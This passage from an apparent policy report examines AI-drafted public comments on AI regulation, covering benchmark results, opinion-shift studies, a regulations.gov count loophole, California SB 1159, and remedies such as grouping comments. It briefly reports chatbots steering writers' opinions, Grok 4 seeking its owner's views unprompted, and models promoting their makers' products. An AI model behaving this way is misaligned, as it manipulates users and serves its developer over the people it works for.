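In such pairs, four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, and four agreed least with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government in 47% of pairs and with unions in 26%, while GPT-5-mini agreed with government in 65% and with unions in 48%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed most with industry, at 68%, and least with unions, at 61%.

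Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, which explains part of the gap. The researchers attribute another part to subject matter, as three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The researchers suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like the lawyers and officials who draft such documents, but they didn't test this.

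Telling a model whom to speak for did little to fix the problem. The researchers gave each model seven personas, including a union and an advocacy group. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with unions rose from 38% to 43%, but GPT-5's fell from 61% to 56%. The Llama models changed more, by 10 to 18 points. With personas, most models covered many more of the claims people had made, but largely because they wrote three to six times as many claims themselves. The share of their claims that matched a human claim rose by at most 2.2 points.

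Giving GPT-5 relevant facts and studies from human comments in other dockets worked better, raising the share of matching claims from 18.1% to 24.7%. This suggests that the model lacked information more than instructions.

The benchmark tests models commenting alone, but a person drafting with a model can supply the kind of information that was missing. The warehouse worker who tells the model about the last bus should get a comment that mentions it. If she types only that she is a worker and opposes the rule, the persona results suggest that the comment will oppose it with arguments about procedure that she may not care about. If 500 workers did the same, the agency could receive 500 objections and learn nothing about their shifts. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

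### Whether writers correct the draft, or come to agree with it

Writers could fix these problems by editing, but most don't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals. For each proposal, the participant gave Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT a rating, some bullet points or a full paragraph, and the model wrote a paragraph expressing that view. Participants then had to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

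Participants changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. The rate was below 30% even when the model was given only a rating and had to supply all the reasons. Some people may have left the text alone because it was right, while others may have wanted to finish a paid task. Someone who chooses to write to an agency would probably take more care.

People may also adopt the view that a model suggests. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with a model that the researchers had set up to suggest sentences favouring one side. They were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their opinions in a survey afterwards had moved towards it too. Later experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci found similar shifts on subjects such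 as the death penalty. Warning people that the assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the model's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always change the text. Someone who writes down their main points before opening the chatbot may be less influenced by its suggestions, though the study didn't test this.

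These experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary chatbot changes a commenter's opinions, because the researchers built their assistants to be one-sided. A shift in opinion also isn't always bad. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion changed their opinions by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 in the control group. They might have thought harder about the question, or the AI might have steered them, and the size of the change doesn't show which. The control group partly caught up by changing their minds more during the discussion.

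### When the toolmaker has a stake in the rule

The company that makes an AI drafting tool often has a direct interest in the outcome of AI policy debates, as it would not in a rule on water heaters. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all filed comments on NIST's request about AI agents, and other commenters could have used those companies' models to draft their own.

A company could instruct its model to favour the company's position, but the model could also become biased without anyone intending it. Models learn from large amounts of public text, including their developers' own policy papers. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contentious subjects. xAI said this was unintended and changed the model's instructions. The case shows that a chatbot can follow its owner's views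 without being told to, although users found out quickly because Grok displayed its searches.

Tests of whether chatbots favour their developers' products are also relevant, but less directly, because a model that recommends its maker's chatbot won't necessarily oppose a rule that would cost its maker money. DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts published in 2025, includes questions that test whether a chatbot promotes its maker's products over competitors', and some of the models tested did.

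The DOCKET results can't settle whether models favour the companies that made them. Models from the competing companies OpenAI and Meta mostly leaned towards government and away from unions, which looks more like a shared tendency than a bias towards one company. But the test covered rules from across the federal government, few of which would affect either company much.

Researchers could test directly for favouritism by using questions on which AI companies disagree, such as whether to restrict models that anyone can download. They could ask each company's model to draft comments for people who hadn't taken a side, then compare the drafts with the companies' own filings. If OpenAI's model supported OpenAI's position in 70% of its drafts, that alone wouldn't show favouritism, because the position might be popular or sensible. If competitors' models supported the same position in 65% of theirs,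 only the five-point difference could be due to favouritism.

The test should also include people who already oppose the company. A model could write the objection they asked for but leave out the strongest argument, and someone who needed help understanding the rule would be unlikely to notice.

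## Whether AI-generated comments weaken democratic input on AI governance

A comment can give officials evidence, show what the public wants, add to the record that a court will read, or make people more willing to accept a decision. AI-generated text damages some of these uses more than others.

### What comments are for

Evidence is the part of public input least vulnerable to AI-generated comments, because staff can check most factual claims no matter who worded them. The Administrative Conference of the United States warned agencies in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that the informational value of computer-generated comments was likely to be "limited or at least different". That warning is too broad now that people use AI models to explain real problems.

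Some evidence depends on who gives it, though. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* gives the example of someone with a prosthetic leg who comments on a disability rule. A model can write the same comment for someone who has no prosthesis. The GAO has pointed out that federal law does not require agencies to verify commenters' identities, so the agency might never find out.

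Officials also learn from comments what people want. Under the law, people can submit "views" as well as data, and the same essay lists decisions that data alone can't settle, such as how to balance recreation against mining on public land. AI policy involves many such decisions, including whether a landlord should be free to reject tenants based on software that nobody can explain.

Even comments based on mistaken beliefs can be useful to an agency. When the Department of Transportation was writing a rule on airbag switches during the Clinton administration, many people wrote in with largely unfounded fears about airbags. The department held focus groups and concluded that a public information campaign would do more for safety than letting everyone switch their airbags off. If one sponsor had generated all those letters, the department might have tried to correct a belief that hardly anyone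 held, although the focus groups would probably have revealed the mistake.

The third use is legal. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the agency had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might not be cost-effective if it covered fewer states. Levin notes that, according to the four dissenting justices, only one comment in a huge file raised this objection, and ambiguously at best. A court can therefore block a rule because the agency overlooked a few sentences in the comments.

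A model can produce fifty plausible objections to an AI rule in minutes, and agency staff would have to read them all to find out which needed an answer. Courts don't require agencies to answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. But models write clearly, and a group that wanted to delay a rule could file its fifty objections separately. Legal scholars worried about well-funded groups swamping agencies with material long before ChatGPT, and models now let groups with much less money do the same.

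Finally, people may accept a rule they dislike if the agency has explained why it rejected their argument. This still works if they had a model draft the argument, as long as they read it and meant it, but a reply to an invented person reassures nobody. But comments may never have done much to make government more equal. Levin describes the work of the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who thinks agencies should take comments seriously but doubts that rulemaking can give everyone an equal voice.

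### Why cheap letters tell officials less

In 2023 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made the case that AI-generated text threatens officials' ability to learn what the public wants. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Officials in a democracy should respond to what people want, so they need to know what that is.
2. They learn it partly from letters and comments. A large number suggests that many people care, and individual wording suggests that those people wrote separately.
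3. Language models make it cheap to produce a large number of individually worded letters.
4. Such letters therefore tell officials less than they used to.

Suppose a state senator receives 1,000 distinct letters against a bill on AI in schools. Before ChatGPT, if each letter took half an hour, they represented 500 hours of work, probably by about 1,000 people. A sponsor could have hired writers to fake them, but at $20 an hour that would have cost $10,000, and one of the writers might have revealed the scheme. Today a sponsor could have a model write all 1,000 in an afternoon for $10, assuming a cent a letter.

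The senator should treat the letters as weaker evidence. Suppose the senator initially sees a 20% chance that the bill worries a large part of the district. In the past, 1,000 distinct letters might have had a 50% chance of arriving if the district was worried and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The letters would then have raised the senator's estimate from 20% to about 93%. If AI makes such letters so easy to produce that the 1% chance rises to 20%, the same letters raise the estimate only to about 38%.

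These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how the change hurts people who write their own letters. If 1,000 parents wrote every word themselves, their letters would still persuade the senator less than before, because someone else could have faked them. The parents can't fix this by writing better letters, since a model could have written those too.

Contacting the people named can still show the senator how many of them object, but not how strongly they feel, because approving a finished draft takes almost no effort.

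The second step is the weakest part of the argument, because letters were never a good measure of public opinion. People who write to senators aren't typical of the public, and campaigns have always encouraged some of them to write. A senator would learn much more about how many people oppose the bill from a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents. The Brennan Center accepts that AI can't easily distort polls, at least for now, but points out that polls are bad at capturing detailed or qualified views. Letters did give senators a sense of people's reasons and how much they cared, and AI makes both easier to fake.

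### The reply that comments are not votes

Many specialists in regulation think the argument exaggerates the danger, because agencies aren't supposed to count comments. *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023), a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, made this reply about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Letters that make the same point raise a single issue, however many there are and whether a person or a model wrote them.

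The GW commentary also relied on technical barriers such as the cap of 500 filings an hour, a less reassuring argument. A campaign could still file 20,000 comments in 40 hours, and comment periods often last weeks. The government can cut off an organisation that abuses the system, but only after it detects the abuse.

The research mostly supports the claim that agencies don't base their decisions on how many comments they receive. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* compared what mass campaigns asked of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with the changes it made, on five features such as deadlines and who the rule covered. The requests fully matched the changes in 19% of the comments and didn't match at all in 54%. Even a full match doesn't prove influence, because the agency may have been planning the change anyway.

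In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) extracted 12,243 separate requirements from EPA rules proposed before ChatGPT's release, matched comments to them and compared them with the final rules, all with the help of a language model. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But within any one rulemaking the difference could easily be due to chance, and most revisions were to requirements that no commenter had addressed.

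Fan and Yao also found no clear sign that it mattered which side commenters took. The agency revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported. They take this as evidence against the idea that agencies simply add up preferences. It is some evidence, but the comparison counts a requirement with one opponent the same as a requirement with a thousand, so we can learn little from it about how an agency reacts to a very large number of comments.

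Agencies often don't act on the substance of comments either. An older study, *When Will They Listen?*, found that on economically important rules, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, and did so more readily when asked to clarify wording than when asked to change policy. More recently, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. If comments of any kind rarely change a rule, fake ones can't do much damage by changing rules.

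The reply is less convincing for decisions about values. The Center for Progressive Reform essay calls "not a plebiscite" a red herring, since nobody proposes to settle rules by counting comments. An agency can ignore the exact total and still learn from thousands of people objecting to a rule as an invasion of privacy. A footnote to the Administrative Conference's 2021 recommendation expressly leaves open what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side.

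The reply also applies only to agencies. A legislator or an elected board member may legitimately care how many people object, as some members of Southern California's air district board apparently did.

### How a false count reached the news

Comment counts also influence politics outside the agency, and in 2026 they were easy to inflate. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) described a flaw in regulations.gov. Anyone who attached a file could say that it contained comments from more than one person and enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to the total of comments received.

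On July 16 they tried this on a Bureau of Land Management notice that had 310 comments. By the next day, the site showed more than a million.

They were investigating a much bigger dispute over a rule proposed by the White House budget office (OMB) that would give political appointees more power over federal grants. AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, wrote that the proposal had received 496,769 comments, and other outlets, including *The New York Times*, reported about 500,000. The Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026) used the same count to argue against the rule.

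Haddad and Marcum first guessed that the true total was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, but by October OMB had posted 164,654. The other 332,000 were not necessarily fraudulent, because a group could honestly have filed one petition and entered the number of signers, which seems to be what the question was for. There was also plenty of real opposition. An analysis by the news outlet STAT and university researchers found that about 95% of the published comments opposed the rule. Still, the headline number was wrong as a count of comments, and reporters had no easy way to know that.

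The government has since fixed the flaw. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found from archived copies of the site that the General Services Administration removed the question on September 4 and gave the total a clearer description six days later. The agency didn't correct the old totals, so the land management notice still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

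Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules from before the repair. For most of them, the numbers of comments received and posted were close. But a maintenance order for one model of Airbus, a kind of rule that usually draws a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. They couldn't prove that someone had inflated the count of comments received, though they had no other explanation. A large gap can also have an innocent cause, such as the EPA's frequent practice of posting one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. That probably explains most of the gap between the 121,798 comments received on the agency's recent water rule and the 2,095 posted.

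None of this required AI, because anyone could do it by typing a number into a box. If anything, the repair makes language models more useful to someone who wants a big total, because that now takes many separate comments, and a model can make them look as though different people wrote them.

Counting a petition as only one comment would also burden honest groups. A reader who had audited large bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 replied to Haddad and Marcum that reputable organisations hadn't inflated their numbers. The reader warned that under such a rule, organisations will tell a million supporters to file separately, and staff will have a harder time finding the useful comments among them.

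The episode shows that comment counts reach the press and campaigners, but not that they change decisions. Marcum and Paine note that dockets with more than 100,000 comments can attract a lot of press, and some agency officials have told researchers that political appointees ask about the numbers. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the committee that controls federal spending, asked OMB to withdraw parts of the grants rule, but she could have had many reasons besides the count. This indirect route, from a public campaign to elected officials and then to the agency, is the one on which nobody reads the comments closely, and Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* treats it as one of the main ways that mass comments might work.

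### What people send to AI dockets

If agencies do judge comments by their substance, most people who commented on AI policy were already offering little of it. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from AI dockets and excluded 76% for being under two pages, because earlier research suggested that such short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had sent at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. After the researchers also removed duplicates and unusable files, 2,664 comments remained.

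Researchers made that rule, not an agency, and even a five-word comment such as "Your definition leaves out chatbots" can be valuable. Still, if officials sort comments in roughly the same way, most individuals who write about AI have little influence over the details, whether or not they use a model.

Tran and colleagues then counted the sources that each remaining comment cited and compared commenters with businesses, allowing for the length of the comment:

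| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

(A few of the smaller differences, including the one for legal sources in government comments, could be due to chance.)

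Businesses cited less in these comments than every other kind of organisation, which is surprising because a common fear is that AI companies will overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Businesses may not need to cite much, because officials already know who they are and what they build. Tran and colleagues don't know what effect any of these citations had, partly because many of the requests have not led to a rule.

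A model could help individuals catch up, since it can add twenty citations to a comment in under a minute. This creates a problem for the reply that agencies weigh substance. Busy staff can't evaluate everything fully, so they probably treat length, citations and technical language as signs that a comment deserves attention. Those signs used to take effort to produce, as distinct letters did, and AI makes both easy.

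Unlike strength of feeling, citations can be checked, but if each check takes ten minutes, twenty would take staff more than three hours. Staff also couldn't assume that the cited papers had passed peer review, because about 42% of the research citations in these comments were to preprints, papers that no journal or conference had yet accepted after review.

### What governments did with comments on AI

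Governments may also do little with comments they have read. Aaronson and Moreno rated Australia, Colombia and the United States equally unresponsive to comments on AI, but the three handled the comments differently.

Colombia took comments on its AI roadmap for just over a week in early 2024. It published the final version six days after the deadline, keeping the draft's structure and giving no indication of what had changed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. They may have done so, but the people who commented had no way to check.

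In the United States, the official in charge of a request for comment on openly downloadable AI models said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". The comment period had six days left. The agency's report that July mentioned the request but didn't show how comments had influenced the report.

Australia's government did better. In its interim response, it matched public concerns to planned actions, discussed individual submissions, including one from an anonymous person, and promised a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. It later set up the group. Aaronson and Moreno give Australia the same overall rating as the other two countries, which seems harsh. They are right, though, that most people don't expect to be heard. In a survey they cite, only 32% of people across OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, thought their government would be likely to adopt views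 expressed in a public consultation.

### Little to lose, or the last of it

These findings suggest that AI-generated text can't do much harm, because individuals already had so little influence. Rossi and Stack (2023) describe studies that consistently find participation in rulemaking "deeply unrepresentative", and in many proceedings no individual comments at all. Limits on commenting may matter more, because people can't influence a rule if nobody asks for their views. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) identified three ways the Trump administration had moved to limit public commenting in its first 100 days.

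*Who Gets Heeded?* concludes that the inequality begins before an agency reads any comments, because some people can find and understand the requirements that affect them and others can't. If so, AI might even reduce that inequality, since models are good at explaining government documents. The US request for comment on downloadable models had nine main questions with 52 parts, and most respondents answered only a few.

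The opposing view is that AI takes away the little influence individuals had. A company's filing carries weight because of the company's name and expertise, and readers know Microsoft is real even if a model drafted its comment. Companies can also lobby, testify and talk to the press. An unknown person relies mainly on their own experience and on how many others agree, and both count for less once a reader suspects that no real person is behind the letter. Even a small loss would therefore widen the gap between individuals and companies.

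Both views have some truth, and which fits better depends on where the comments go. In formal rulemaking, where an agency must answer significant arguments whoever makes them, individuals probably have more to gain from help with drafting than to lose from letters that take little effort to write. In a legislature or on an elected board, where numbers legitimately count, the loss could be serious. Nobody has measured this loss, for example by asking legislators' staff how much weight they gave to constituents' letters before and after ChatGPT.

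AI policy is more vulnerable to AI-generated comments than most subjects because governments have mostly gathered public views on it outside formal rulemaking. There, officials don't have to respond to good arguments, and nothing prevents them from being swayed by the number of comments.

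## What agencies, legislatures and forums can do about it

When officials and moderators worry about AI-generated comments, their concern may be AI wording, false names, or campaigns that make a few people look like many. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't address the others, and most remedies make it harder for some honest people to take part.

### Official advice to federal agencies

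The main official advice in the United States is *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For mass comments, ACUS recommends software that groups identical or nearly identical letters, and suggests that agencies welcome one comment with many signatures in place of many copies. It also recommends that agencies, where feasible, flag comments they have identified as computer-generated or keep them apart from the rest. Under its recommendations, people who find their names on comments they didn't send should be able to ask the agency to remove the comment or their name, even after the comment deadline.

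The advice on computer-generated comments is the most outdated. An agency that followed it today would have to rely on detectors that make mistakes, and would separate a disabled person's AI-drafted letter from her neighbours' letters for no good reason. The advice on false names still makes sense, but it depends on people finding out that their names were used. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) lets each agency decide whether to notify them. Kenneth Langsam, whose name appeared in the net neutrality docket, was dead and could not have asked for a correction. None of this advice is binding, as ACUS noted when it published the text.

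In November 2024 Revesz, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, described what the government had done since. One agency had used a grouping tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Regulations.gov had a CAPTCHA, and the office was working on further checks at submission. The office had also set up an informal working group in which agencies shared tips on dealing with false names. Revesz also accepted that generative AI might help newcomers write comments, a possibility the 2021 recommendation does not mention.

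The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) supported a federal bill on mass and computer-generated comments because the bill's changes were small and left the comment process intact, though it would have given agencies new duties to search and report. The current House bill would do little about comments filed under stolen names.

ACUS returned to the subject on October 26, 2026, when it published a request for comments on how agencies process public comments. Marcum and Paine mention this request as a reason for building their dashboard of comment counts. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the project covers how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI. The full membership would consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will probably have to rely on the 2021 advice for at least another year.

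### Checking that the named person sent the comment

CAPTCHAs and limits on bulk filing are the lightest checks. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) records a discussion in which officials, academics and company staff compared regulations.gov with the Federal Communications Commission's own system. The commission was reluctant to use a CAPTCHA, and accepted anonymous, bulk and apparently spam comments because of how it read the law. Regulations.gov added a CAPTCHA and filing limits after 2017 and has not received spam on the scale the commission did. This is some evidence that the barriers work, but perhaps nobody has paid for a comparable campaign against an agency that uses the site.

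An agency can go further by emailing a confirmation link to the address on the form and counting the comment only once somebody clicks it. This would stop a campaign that entered people's real email addresses without asking them, but not one that paired real names with addresses it controlled, and a model could easily manage a thousand inboxes. The burden on honest people is small, although some will lose their comment because a spam filter catches the message, and others don't have email.

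An agency can also check a random sample afterwards, as the Southern California air district tried to do. It got only five replies from 172 people, which shows how poorly this works if staff send one message and wait. Suppose an agency picks 300 of 20,000 named senders at random, tries them repeatedly by phone and post, and reaches 200, of whom 30 (15%) deny sending anything. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 10%, if all 100 people it couldn't reach had consented, to 43%, if none had. But even 10% of 20,000 is 2,000 false comments, enough to justify an investigation, and the agency would have tried to contact only 300 people.

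Requiring government identification would be the strongest check and by far the most harmful. An engineer at an AI company who wants to tell a regulator about skipped safety tests may be afraid to give a name. An undocumented immigrant with first-hand experience of software that immigration officers use has an obvious reason not to upload a document to a government website. Some citizens have no current identification. Thousands of individuals who answered the AI Action Plan request gave no real name, and an identification requirement might have deterred many of them.

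Some laws already protect anonymity. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, pointed out to California legislators that people can comment at the state's local public meetings anonymously or under an alias. The federal recommendation endorses software that tests whether a commenter is human, but not software that makes commenters prove who they are.

How strictly officials should check who sent a comment depends on how they will use it. A legislature that publishes a tally of sign-ins for and against a bill is counting people, so it has good reason to confirm each one. An agency weighing an argument about the definition of "high-risk" AI loses nothing if the argument is unsigned. The AI Action Plan request fell between these cases. It sensibly limited each respondent to one response, but officials could not enforce that limit on people who gave no name.

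### California's law against faked participation

California has gone further than ACUS. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1159 on September 30, 2026. The final votes were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the final text and notes that most bills signed in a given year take effect the following January.

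The law specifies that an AI system is not a "person" entitled to comment, attend meetings or request records under several state laws. It also forbids knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" took part in a government proceeding. That wording appears to cover invented people as well as stolen names. The law would apply to proceedings about AI as well as those about air quality.

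People may still use AI for their own comments, including as an assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This allows the warehouse worker to have a model draft her letter, but it may not allow a resident to have an agent object to every housing project in the state, even if she means every objection.

The law has a serious gap because its ban covers only deception that uses AI. The companies behind both disputed Californian campaigns deny using AI, and nobody has shown otherwise. If the denials are true, the new ban would not have applied to either campaign, whoever supplied the false names. Even if a model wrote the letters, a defendant could argue that the false names came from an ordinary spreadsheet. A simpler law would ban knowingly filing a comment in someone else's name without permission, whatever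 the technology. ACUS noted in 2021 that this might already be a crime under state or federal law.

The new ban also sets no penalty of its own. Penalties deter only campaigns that expect to be caught, and investigations are slow. New York's attorney general did not publish the findings on the 2017 net neutrality comments until 2021.

Agencies may use certain verification tools to find out whether AI was involved. But the tools that AI companies must provide under California law cover audio, images and video, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June hearing. These tools might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, but they would not work on an emailed letter.

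The same analysis lists the objections. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, feared that an agency could declare somebody an AI and then ignore that person's comment or records request. It also worried for reporters and researchers who use AI to send the same request to many agencies. Oakland Privacy argued that officials had no clear criteria for telling human comments from machine ones, and couldn't do it accurately without invading people's privacy. The committee then added the exemption for personal use, which partly answers these objections. But the exemption doesn't define an ordinary volume, so a reporter who writes to all 58 counties in a day might reasonably worry that it doesn't apply.

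The committee's staff conceded that it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have", since no agency was treating AI systems as people. Supporters were more confident, partly because they overstated the evidence. A coalition of local governments told the committee that "many" of the people contacted in Southern California had denied knowing about their emails, but only three had done so.

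### Asking commenters to disclose

An agency could add a box to its form asking whether the commenter used AI. This addresses only AI wording, and the answer would be hard to interpret, because a ticked box could mean that AI corrected a comma or that it invented the commenter. The burden would fall on honest people, especially those who write in a second language or have a disability, since a campaign that already uses false names would lie about using AI too. The EA Forum tried mandatory disclosure and dropped it after two months.

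Officials would do better to ask whether anyone organised or paid for a comment. American courts have a similar rule for outside groups that file briefs in a case, which must generally say whether one of the parties wrote or paid for the brief. The answer would also help officials judge the comment's purpose, which mattered more than an AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. Small groups and their donors would lose some privacy. Sponsors could still lie, but a false statement about funding would give investigators a specific claim to check.

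Forum members can also question an author in public. Moderators could ask a newcomer two or three questions about a suspicious post before rejecting it. The newcomer could paste the questions into a chatbot, so questions about specific experience work better than questions about general knowledge. Asking questions also takes moderators' time.

### Grouping comments by argument

Staff can group all comments that make the same point and answer the point once, so that 20,000 repetitions get no more attention than one letter. This is the most useful remedy for ordinary rulemaking because it deals with misleading volume without anyone having to find out who or what wrote the comments.

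The tool in Revesz's example cut the pile by 90%, but older software mostly compares wording, and a model can word each letter differently. Newer systems can group letters by meaning, as Spangher and colleagues did, though less reliably at some agencies than at others. A wrong grouping can hide the one useful sentence in a letter. If software files the warehouse worker's comment under "opposes automated scheduling", staff may miss the part about the last bus. Staff should read a random sample from each group, and the software should flag any point in a letter that the others in its group don't make.

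Grouping also has a political drawback. In 2021 Free Press, which campaigned for net neutrality, said agencies must not treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones, and worried that a draft of the ACUS recommendation might still "denigrate" mass comments as disruptive. The Center for Progressive Reform also thinks that ignoring expressions of preference goes too far. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years, had the opposite concern. May wrote that the flood of comments in 2017 often overwhelmed the commission, and supported the recommendation only because it took no position on how much numbers should count.

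ACUS partly avoids the conflict by advising agencies to count identical comments in any total they publish and, if they have the resources, to report the number of duplicates separately. Readers can then see, for example, that 18,000 people signed one letter and 400 wrote their own. Those numbers are worth publishing only if somebody has checked a sample of the names.

### Asking a random sample of the public

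Comments are a poor way to find out what most people want, so an agency or legislature that needs to know could survey randomly selected adults. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The sponsor of a letter campaign can't change the result in its favor by sending more letters, so a survey removes the incentive to fake volume, which checks on comments can't fully do.

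A survey needs random selection because an online poll open to anyone is as easy to flood as a docket. Some people who answer online surveys for money also paste in chatbot answers. An agency could instead draw home addresses at random and interview people by phone or in person. Many will refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. Whoever writes the questions also has a lot of influence over the answers, particularly on AI, where many people have never thought about the choice the regulator faces.

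A citizens' assembly is a slower and more expensive way to deal with that ignorance. The organisers invite people at random, choose perhaps a hundred who resemble the population in age, sex, region and education, and usually pay them. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 members recommended in 2017 that parliament be free to change the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year. That case is encouraging, but most people could already understand the question. An assembly on how to test AI models would depend far more on which experts it heard.

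In the United States, neither method could replace notice and comment, which entitles every interested person to be heard. Federal agencies also generally need approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public, which makes quick surveys difficult. ACUS suggests using new ways of consulting people alongside comments, partly to reach communities that seldom comment. An agency writing an AI rule could draw evidence from the comments and use a survey to find out how many people would accept the rule's trade-off.

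### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost to genuine participants |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA and filing limits | Automated volume | Low, though some disabled people struggle with CAPTCHAs |
| Confirmation message | Some false attribution | Low; excludes people without email unless there is another route |
| Contacting a random sample | False attribution | Low; affects only the people contacted |
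| Government identification | False attribution and repeat filing | High, especially for anonymous speakers and people without documents |
| Disclosure of AI use | AI wording | Moderate; invites suspicion of honest users |
| Disclosure of sponsors | Misleading volume | Low to moderate; some loss of privacy |
| Penalties for false names | False attribution | Low if the law is clear, higher if officials must guess who used AI |
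| Grouping by argument | Misleading volume | Moderate; strength of feeling may count for less |
| Random survey or assembly | Misleading volume | Low, but most people aren't selected |

Grouping comments by argument and checking a random sample of names would address much of the danger in most AI dockets, with little burden on honest commenters. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether a model wrote a comment.

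### Agencies that read comments with AI

Agencies already use AI to analyze the comments they receive. The CDO Council (2021), a body of federal data officers, reported on a pilot of language-processing software for comment analysis. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which carries an extract from a Bloomberg report, describes two current examples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and detect their sentiment.

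Sorting comments by subject is probably safer than sorting them by position. Officials insist that comments aren't votes, but a tool that labels each one as support or opposition turns the docket into a tally, which a campaign could inflate. The tool also handles mixed views badly. An official who sees only the label will miss the specific change requested in a comment such as "I'd support this if small clinics had another year."

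Some agencies may have gone further. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, reports that a student advocacy group's legal complaint alleges that the Department of Education apparently used AI to review and answer public comments. Skerry's employer, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

### A model that drafted a rule

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) tested what might happen if an agency let a model do more than sort comments. Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 2021 Department of Transportation proposal on when airlines must refund the fee for a late bag, along with all the substantive comments, and asked for a final rule. Of about 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso then repeated the test with only four comments, two from each side, which covered most of the same issues.

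| | Original proposal | Model with all comments | Model with four comments | Actual final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due after a domestic flight | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due after an international flight | 25 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length |
| Clock starts | When the passenger can leave the plane | When the passenger reports the bag | When the passenger can leave the plane | When the passenger can leave the plane |
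| Clock stops once the bag is ready for pickup at the airport | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every important change the model made to the proposal favoured the airlines when it was given all the comments. When it was given two comments from each side, its draft was much closer to the department's rule, though stricter on airlines for long international flights. Raso concluded that the number of comments on one side may influence a model more than it should. If so, a campaign could change a draft rule just by repeating the same argument, which shouldn't work on a careful official.

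The test is too small to establish this. It covers one rule and one model that is now far out of date, and Raso compared single drafts, although a model can give different answers to the same request. Removing 25 comments also removed the details in them. The first draft justified its longer deadlines by the difficulties of low-cost and international carriers, so the model may have been responding to the airlines' arguments rather than to the number of comments. A better test would keep the arguments the same, add 50 reworded copies of one side's letter, and run each version many times.

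Raso found the model much better at summarising. Its summaries generally captured the main points, and Raso thinks such summaries could save staff a lot of time and make them less likely to overlook something.

### The duty to give reasons

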